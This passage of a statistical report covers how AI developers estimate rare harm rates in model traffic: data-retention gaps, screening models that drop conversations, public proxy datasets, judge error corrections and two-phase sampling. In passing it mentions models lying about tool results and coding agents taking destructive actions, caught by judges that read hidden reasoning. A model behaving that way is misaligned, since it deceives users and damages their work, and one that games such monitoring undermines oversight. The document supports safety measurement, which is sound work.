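The difference between sampled and unsampled traffic also depends on the kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of use. A developer that can sample only coding conversations could therefore be wrong to assume that the rate in personal conversations is at most five times as high. For destructive actions by coding agents, the coding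 conversations would probably have the higher rate.

An outside auditor can rarely check any of this, but can calculate how high the harmful-output rate in the uncovered traffic would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a regulator would act if the overall rate exceeded 0.5%. If 20% of traffic is uncovered and the rate in the covered traffic is 0.25%, the rate in the uncovered traffic would have to exceed 1.5%, six times the covered rate. People can then debate whether a rate that high is plausible without agreeing on a best estimate.

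The best evidence would be a random sample from the uncovered traffic, however small. If a judge read a random 2,000 of the 250,000 private conversations and found no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate in private conversations would be 0.15%. The upper bound on the overall rate would fall from 20.2% to 0.23%, before allowing for sampling error in the covered part. If only some customers agreed to take part, the result would apply only to their conversations.

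Such a sample need not expose anyone's text to the developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse in content that OpenAI's staff cannot read. The staff see only the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that can keep the logs in the customer's cloud storage and send alerts directly to the customer.

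Alerts alone would not give a harm rate, because they leave out whatever the detector misses. But a judge running inside the same protected storage could label a random sample and release only the counts. OpenAI already has something close to such a sample for its Decisions API, where one privacy arrangement lets it retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. If OpenAI draws that sample at random and records each request's selection probability, it can compute design weights for those requests.

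### What developers' logs leave out

Williams and colleagues drew the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's deployment-simulation study from only part of the company's traffic. They excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, business, API and employee traffic, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Only some of these gaps would be hard to close. The study dropped attachments because of technical limits in its processing pipeline, which OpenAI could presumably fix. The gap left by users who refuse to share their data would be harder to close. Temporary Chats had no chance of entering the study, but a safety team might be able to sample them, because OpenAI can keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

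The exclusions could greatly change the estimated rate of a rare harm. If half of all traffic were excluded and had up to five times the rate of the sampled traffic, GPT-5.4's overall rate of disallowed self-harm content could be as high as 11.1 cases per 100,000 turns, rather than 3.7. The study's search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same limit, since a failure that occurs only when users attach files would not have appeared at any sample size.

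The study's separate test of coding agents used sessions by OpenAI employees. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from the sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. Sessions by outside programmers could not be selected, and neither could employee sessions with incomplete records.

Retention rules create further gaps, and several of them depend on whether a classifier flagged the conversation. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the older of the company's zero-data-retention arrangements, under which Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts and replies after returning the reply. If its safety systems flag a session, however, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI can apply a comparable arrangement, called Safety Retention, to particular customers and models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review what its classifiers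 flag, while the customer's other content stays out of the logs.

For these customers, the surviving text is little help in estimating the harm rate. Suppose a company sends 100,000 requests, a classifier flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 200 of the flagged requests, or 20%, led to harmful replies. The harm rate across all the company's traffic could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.2%, because nobody can read the 99,000 unflagged requests. Giving each flagged request a weight of 100 would still produce an estimate of 20%.

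Other rules exclude traffic based on where customers store their data. OpenAI lets business customers choose a storage region, but for regions outside the United States it requires approval for special controls on its abuse-monitoring logs. The commonly chosen controls keep customers' text out of those logs. A sample from the ordinary logs would therefore tend to underrepresent companies that keep their data in Europe, India or Japan, and possibly the languages their users write in.

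Coverage can differ between models from the same developer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, whose prompts and replies the company keeps for at least 30 days by default. Customers with zero data retention can still use other Claude models without Anthropic storing their conversations. If a bank turns on retention to use Fable, its conversations with Fable can be sampled, but its conversations with another model cannot. A difference in measured harm rates between the two models could then come from which customers each sample includes.

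Retention rules have changed even for a single model. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention requirement in June 2026, then offered eligible customers temporary zero retention for the Fable models until they could move to the new system with customer-controlled storage. A developer charting Fable's harm rate over those months would be comparing different groups of customers unless it included only those whose data it held throughout.

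Individual users' choices matter most for older logs. Anthropic may keep a consumer's conversations in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them, but it does not train on Incognito chats. It deletes business customers' Incognito chats within 30 days unless a system flags them, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days, but may keep it if it had already unlinked the conversation from the user's account.

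Google's rules have kept conversations longer if human reviewers read them. By default, Google deletes a user's activity after 18 months, according to Google's *Gemini*. Under a privacy notice from March 2025, it kept reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. If reviewers read suspicious conversations more often than others, an archive of conversations from two years ago would contain too many suspicious ones. Even when users turn off the setting that saves activity, Google uses their conversations to protect its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers", according to its May 2026 notice.

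A developer should therefore record which rules applied on the day it drew each sample and how many conversations each rule excluded. Nobody can calculate u without these counts, and they reveal little about any individual.

### Conversations that a screening model removed

Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment covered consumer traffic better than most studies do. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of them.

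A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened all the randomly selected conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated only the 110,233 that passed. The other 1,389,164 had no chance of being rated. The published rate is calculated as if none of them had severe problems, so any severe cases among them bias it downwards.

To find out how much the screening model missed, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screening model removed 11.7% of the conversations in which the larger model found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. (The study's summary figure of "almost 90%" retained also counts signs of risk such as a vulnerable user.)

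Suppose the screening model removed the same share of severe reality-distortion cases in ordinary traffic. The published rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and dividing by 0.883, the share the model kept, gives about 1,291. The model would then have removed about 151 severe cases, and the corrected rate would be 0.086%.

It is less clear that the 11.7% applies to the main sample. The study found that the screening model missed mild cases more often than moderate or severe ones, so the share of severe cases it missed may be smaller. But conversations that users rate are unusual. The screening model passed 21.6% of them but only 7.35% of the random sample, and it may miss more problems in ordinary traffic. If it missed 30% of severe cases there, the true rate would be 0.109%.

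A random sample of the removed conversations would settle most of this. Having Opus rate 10,000 of them would add 9% to the number of ratings. Each sampled conversation would have a design weight of about 139, while the 110,233 conversations that passed would keep a weight of 1. If there were 151 missed cases, the sample would contain about one on average, and each one found would raise the estimated rate by 0.009 percentage points.

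That is too few cases to measure the loss precisely, but enough to rule out a large one. Without evidence about the removed conversations, the rate could be anywhere from 0.076% to 92.7%. If the 10,000 extra ratings turned up no severe case, that upper limit would fall to about 0.10%. With 50,000 extra ratings, the team would expect to find about five missed cases, and the standard error from this part of the estimate would be about 0.004 percentage points.

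The extra ratings would have to follow the study's definitions. The researchers also had the screening model remove conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they did not think a model should empower people to pursue harmful goals. If Opus rated those conversations as ordinary missed cases, the corrected rate would measure something different from the published one.

### Public conversations as a stand-in

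Outside researchers usually have no access to a developer's logs, so for them nearly all traffic is uncovered. One alternative is WildChat, a public dataset of anonymised conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to the publication of their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat could replace OpenAI's own data. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had the model write a new final reply. They then compared the share of bad replies in each category with the rate in production after the model's release.

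The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent traffic. If the true rate were 0.25%, an error of that size would give an estimate of 0.10% or 0.61%. For most categories, the average error was below a factor of three. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, it was right 63.9% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

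Some of this error would remain even if WildChat matched current traffic perfectly. At 3.7 cases per 100,000 turns, a sample of 100,000 replies could easily contain from one to eight cases. A larger sample would reduce that noise, but not the error from using old conversations by a particular group of volunteers.

External researchers also cannot see the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's judge used to detect misaligned behaviour such as lying about tool results. When the judge did not have this reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

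An auditor could weight WildChat's conversations to match the topics in current traffic. This would improve the estimates if people who discuss the same topic today get harmful replies about as often as WildChat's volunteers would. But weighting can't account for uses missing from the dataset. Nobody who first used a chatbot in 2026 could have contributed to it, and people who knew their conversations would become public may have avoided discussing their most sensitive problems.

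The test is also limited by the gaps in OpenAI's logs. Its benchmark was the production rate in the traffic that the study covered, so the 2.44-fold error does not show how well WildChat represents Temporary Chats, business customers or people who refused to share their data. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so the error also does not show whether public data would work for other developers' models. Williams and colleagues say that public stand-ins for coding-agent traffic would need separate validation.

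## Errors in the harm labels

Weights correct for how a team chose its conversations, but they don't correct wrong labels. If a judge gives conversation i the label ŷᵢ (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise), the expected value of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate over repeated samples is Σŷᵢ/N, the share of all N conversations in the log that the judge would label harmful. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that share, but the share itself may be far from the true harm rate.

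The size of the gap depends on two error rates. The judge's *recall*, r, is the share of harmful conversations that it labels harmful. Its *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it labels harmful. If the true harm rate is θ, the log holds θN harmful conversations, of which the judge labels rθN correctly, and (1 − θ)N harmless ones, of which it labels f(1 − θ)N wrongly. Adding these and dividing by N gives

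measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues use this formula to show how sensitive estimates of rare harms are to false positives. If the true rate is 0.1%, f is 0.1% and r is 0.90, the measured rate is 0.09% + 0.0999%, or about 0.19%, which is about 90% too high. The judge correctly labels 99.9% of harmless conversations, but these outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so more than half of its positive labels are false.

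Missed harms matter less than false positives when harm is rare. If recall fell from 0.90 to 0.50, the measured rate would fall only from 0.19% to 0.15%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and recall of 0.90, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 1%. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

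For the rarest harms, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases. OpenAI's judge flagged 3.7 turns per 100,000 as containing disallowed self-harm content. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 100 per 100,000 even if GPT-5.4 had never produced any. The judge's false positive rate was therefore at most about 3.7 per 100,000, but we can't tell from the measured rate how many of the flagged cases were real.

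Switching judges can also change the estimated harm rate even when the true rate stays the same. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A team that switches judges should have the old and new judges label the same sample for a while.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a team knows r and f, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

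θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge labels every conversation in the million-conversation week. It catches 2,245 of the 2,495 harmful conversations (r = 0.900) and wrongly flags 998 of the 997,505 harmless ones (f = 0.100%). It labels 3,243 conversations harmful in total, for a measured rate of 0.324%. Subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by r − f (0.899) recovers the true rate of 0.2495%.

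In practice the team has to estimate r and f from conversations that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(measured rate) + θ² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ)² Var(f̂)] / (r − f)²,

where r̂ and f̂ are the estimates. For a rare harm, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about recall hardly matters, while (1 − θ)² is close to 1. Suppose people check the judge's labels on 1,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations. They would expect to find about five false positives, but could easily find two or nine. Uncertainty about f then contributes 0.050 percentage points to the standard error, and uncertainty about r contributes 0.003. Cutting the first figure to 0.010 would take about 123,000 harmless conversations.

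The correction in this example removes a bias of 0.075 points but introduces a standard error of 0.050. For a judge with fewer false positives, the correction could add more error than it removes. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors r and f. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change that the metric is meant to detect.

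The error rates need design weights too. Dobi and colleagues point out that a judge may make more mistakes on risky or popular content, so r and f in the formula are averages over all traffic. A validation set chosen for convenience would give different averages. Pinterest therefore draws its validation sample using the same probability design as its main sample and applies the same weights.

Skipping this step can produce a negative estimate of the harm rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the 8,000 harmless conversations that the classifier flagged, but only 0.06% of the other harmless ones. Over the whole log, f is still 0.1%. If people check the even split of 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations, they would expect about 81 false positives among 3,599 harmless conversations, or 2.3%. Using that unweighted figure in the correction gives a harm rate of −2.2%. Weighting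 the flagged conversations by 5 and the unflagged ones by 495 returns the estimate of f to 0.1%.

### Two-phase sampling

Another approach corrects the judge's total directly and never needs r or f. In *two-phase sampling*, a team takes a cheap measurement of many units and an expensive one of a random subset. Here the judge labels the whole log, and people label a subset in which each conversation has a known inclusion probability πᵢ. If yᵢ is the label that people give, the estimated harm rate is

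(1/N) × [sum of ŷᵢ over the whole log + sum of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/πᵢ over the checked conversations].

The difference yᵢ − ŷᵢ is 1 for a harm the judge missed, −1 for a false positive and 0 when the judge was right. The second sum is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the total of these errors, so over repeated draws it averages Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ). Adding this to the judge's total gives

Σŷᵢ + Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) = Σyᵢ,

which is the number of conversations that people would call harmful if they read the whole log. The judge's labels cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is terrible. (This is Basu's method of guessing every outcome before the draw, with the judge supplying the guesses.)

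The proof requires that every conversation has a chance of being checked by a person and that the judge's labels do not depend on which conversations people check. So a team that rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes, then relabels the log, needs a new human-checked sample. If the judge reads only a sample of the log, each of its labels gets that sample's design weight, and each error is divided by the probability that the conversation was selected for the judge times the probability that it was then selected for human checking.

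In the million-conversation week, suppose people check 1,000 of the conversations that the judge labelled harmful and 5,000 of the rest.

| | Judge's label: harmful | Judge's label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 3,243 | 996,757 |
| Errors in the log | 998 false positives | 250 missed harms |
| Conversations that people check | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Design weight | 3.24 | 199 |
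| Errors expected among the checks | 308 | 1.25 |
| Expected correction | −998 | +250 |
| Standard error of the correction | 39 | 223 |

The expected estimate is 3,243 − 998 + 250 = 2,495 harmful conversations, with a standard error of 226 conversations, or 0.023 percentage points. Missed harms account for 97% of the variance, and each one that people find adds 199 conversations to the estimate. In about 28% of samples, people find none, and the estimate is about 0.22%. Even then, the judge could have missed up to about 600 harmful conversations (the 95% upper limit), so the usual standard error is as misleading here as it was for unflagged conversations.

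The estimate needs human checks of the judge's negatives as well as its positives, even though the 5,000 checks of negatives find almost no harms. Checking only the positives would leave out the 250 harms the judge misses every week, just as a rate leaves out harms in conversations that a screening model discards and nobody rates. The estimate also needs the weights, because a plain average of the 6,000 errors would lower the judge's rate by 5.1 percentage points, to −4.8%.

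With this design, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives exactly the same answer, provided the team estimates r and f with the design weights. The weighted true positives and false positives add up to the 3,243 conversations that the judge labelled harmful, and the only harm rate consistent with that total is the two-phase estimate. The methods differ when the human sample is uniform. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that two-phase correction then has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. The choice of which conversations to check matters more:

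| Use of 6,000 human labels | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample, no judge | 0.064 |
| Uniform sample, Rogan-Gladen | 0.050 |
| Uniform sample, two-phase correction | 0.045 |
| 1,000 judge positives and 5,000 negatives, two-phase correction | 0.023 |

Using a poor judge can make the estimate from a uniform sample less precise than ignoring the judge. For a rare harm, the variance with the judge depends on how often the judge is wrong, which is about f + (1 − r)θ, while the variance without it depends on θ. The judge therefore helps only if f is less than rθ, that is, if more than half of its positive labels are correct. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the judge narrowly fails this test.

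### One estimator, several names

Survey statisticians call the two-phase formula the *difference estimator*. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Machine-learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference*, after the 2023 paper of that title by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. Mozer argues that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged this history, although the 2023 paper says that its formula for a mean is the difference estimator.

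Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that are valid for any prediction model. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. Mozer shows that this too has an older equivalent, the generalised regression estimator.

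The difference estimator belongs to design-based inference, whereas prediction-powered inference usually treats the logged conversations as random draws from a wider population. Design-based inference is better suited to estimating last week's harm rate, but the difference between the two approaches is negligible when people label only a small part of the log.

*Design-based supervised learning* applies the correction to regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each document's label with a corrected one:

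ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + Rᵢ(yᵢ − ĝᵢ)/πᵢ.

Here ĝᵢ is a prediction based on the judge's label and other features, and Rᵢ is 1 if people labelled the document. A corrected label can be negative or greater than 1, but its average is right, so the researcher can regress it on topic or language. In one of their simulations, labels that were 90% accurate biased an uncorrected regression so badly that its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. The pseudo-likelihood method, which uses only the human labels, weighted by 1/πᵢ, is also valid, but it doesn't use the judge's labels for the other documents.

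These methods still need to handle samples with unequal weights. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (November 2026) describes a survey-weighted version of prediction-powered inference, which weights the average error when the labelled survey has design weights.

### Checking where the judge is unsure

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the model's uncertainty to choose which labels to check. Their estimator is the two-phase formula with unequal πᵢ. When all the πᵢ are equal, it reduces to ordinary prediction-powered inference. In their basic rule for yes-or-no labels, πᵢ is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated probability of a "yes". In at least one of their experiments, this approach needed at least 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

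In the million-conversation week, suppose the judge outputs a probability with each label, and 20,000 of its negatives are borderline and contain 200 of the 250 missed harms. If people check 1,000 borderline negatives and 4,000 others, the standard error falls from 0.023 to 0.013 percentage points, with no extra labels.

Sampling in proportion to the chance of an error would lose this gain. A borderline negative is about 195 times as likely as another negative to be a missed harm, so about 4,000 of the 5,000 checks would go to borderline cases. The standard error would be 0.023 again, because each of the 50 missed harms outside the borderline group would have a weight of nearly 1,000. As with risk scores, the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the chance of an error.

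Uncertainty scores can also be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor scores can make estimates very noisy and proposes a more robust sampling method. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth rule that turns the scores into selection probabilities that minimize the estimate's variance. A developer would have little data to learn such a rule from, since a typical sample contains only one or two missed harms, so a few broad strata seem safer.

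Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, tested stratified sampling on school essays. They had ChatGPT grade every essay, then compared several ways of choosing 30% of them for human grading. They used 5,294 essays from a trial of a literacy programme to estimate the programme's effect, and a separate dataset of 25,996 essays to estimate the average grade. The table shows how many times larger the variance was than if people had graded every essay.

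| Method | Literacy trial | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| ChatGPT corrected with a simple random sample | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Strata sampled in proportion to their size | 2.44 | 1.93 |
| Strata sampled by Neyman allocation | 2.35 | 1.88 |

Stratifying by ChatGPT's own grade worked well because the size of its errors varied with that grade. ChatGPT's grades were too high overall, and most inflated for the essays it rated highest. A simple random sample may by chance include too many of those essays, whereas a stratified sample includes the right share.

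Mozer and colleagues found that Neyman allocation added little, even though they calculated it from ChatGPT's true errors, which a team would not know in practice. They recommend proportional sampling as the default.

That advice does not apply to rare harms. In each essay dataset, the standard deviation of ChatGPT's errors was at most about 1.6 times as large in one stratum as in another. In the million-conversation week, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.46 among its positives and 0.016 among its negatives, a ratio of about 29. Proportional sampling would check only about 20 of the positives, and the variance would be three times as large as when checking 1,000 positives and 5,000 negatives.

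### Judges that treat groups differently

A correction that is right for the overall rate can bias a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B both have a harm rate of 0.25%, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of A's harmless replies and 0.2% of B's, perhaps because B quotes users' requests more often. The judge's rates are about 0.32% and 0.42%. If the team estimates one average error from both models' replies and subtracts it from both rates, the false gap of 0.1 points remains, so each model needs its own correction. Mozer shows that the bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors, which more human labels do not reduce.

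Separate corrections require more labels, so a team may want to reuse old ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that Rogan-Gladen remains valid when the validation set contains a different share of harmful cases from the traffic, as long as the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same in both. An unweighted difference estimator would be biased in this situation. With Rogan-Gladen, a developer could therefore estimate r and f from a test set in which half the cases are harmful. But test cases are often clearer or trickier than real ones, so the error rates may differ. A team does not need to assume equal error rates if it can sample cases from the log with known probabilities for people to check.

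Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which sharing a judge's error rates between models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The study compared two models' answers to biology questions and measured the judge's quality by *Youden's J*, which is r − f. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those by Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model, with a confidence interval, before they trust a corrected comparison.

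For a rare harm, two judges with the same J can produce quite different measured rates. A judge with r = 0.900 and f = 0.1% has the same J as one with r = 0.901 and f = 0.2%, but if the true harm rate is 0.1%, the first would measure 0.19% and the second 0.29%. A developer should therefore publish f itself next to the measured rate.

The judge's errors can also create a trend within a single dataset. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" (or a related word such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed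 it falling by 0.12 points.

Correcting for Haiku's average error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula increased the false rise to 2.02 points per level, because the formula divides a trend by r − f, which was about 0.46. A random sample of 1,000 human labels with known selection probabilities was enough to rule out Haiku's trend. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, but another feature could cause the same problem there. A developer that studies whether harm increases over long conversations should check the judge's errors on early and late turns separately.

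Pinterest's product experiments rely on a similar assumption about groups. The company runs too many experiments for a judge to label a sample from each, so it uses the risk score as a *surrogate*, a cheap stand-in for the label. It applies the violation rates from its daily sample to each group's mix of scores:

estimated rate = sum over score ranges of (group's share of views in the range) × (overall violation rate in the range).

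According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, the system covers about 250 groups a day without extra labelling. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the judge-based estimate 92% of the time.

The method works if a given score means the same thing in every group. In an experiment that filtered out items with high scores, one category fell by 19% according to the judge's labels but 27% according to the surrogate, and a second fell by 24% and 36% respectively. The risk is greater for an AI developer, because a new model may fail in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data. If those failures do not raise the risk scores, the estimated harm rate does not change. The audits also cannot detect the judge's errors, because the surrogate was trained on the same judge's labels.

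### When people disagree

All of these corrections treat reviewers' labels as correct, but reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly called 0.1% of the 5,000 judge negatives they check harmful, they would record about five false "missed harms", each with a weight of 199, and the estimated harm rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.35%. Having more reviewers look at the few conversations recorded as missed harms takes little time and removes most of this error. It does not recover harms that the first reviewer overlooked, so the team also needs a second review of a random sample of the conversations that both the judge and the first reviewer called harmless.

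Labels are more accurate when they come from a majority vote of several reviewers than from one reviewer. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, when both were compared with experts' labels. Majority voting helps most when reviewers make unrelated mistakes, and less when a conversation is ambiguous and they all misread it the same way.

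Some disagreements about labels are not mistakes. Dobi and colleagues report that their judge's false positives are rarely benign and typically lie close to the policy boundary. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. That procedure is then part of the definition of harm, because a different one would give a different "true" rate.

Suppose three reviewers read every conversation in the million-conversation week, so there is no sampling error. All three call 1,500 conversations harmful, exactly two call another 995 harmful, and only one calls a further 3,000 harmful. The harm rate is 0.15% if the definition requires all three to agree, 0.25% if it requires a majority, and 0.55% if one reviewer is enough. A single randomly chosen reviewer would give 0.32% on average.

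The rate also depends on what reviewers can see. In the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, the original raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment that each reply answered, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. The change of raters may explain part of this sixfold difference, but neither group's rate was obviously closer to the true one. A developer that publishes a harm rate should therefore state how much of the conversation reviewers saw and how many had to agree. It can also publish the rate at each level of agreement, using the same design weights throughout.
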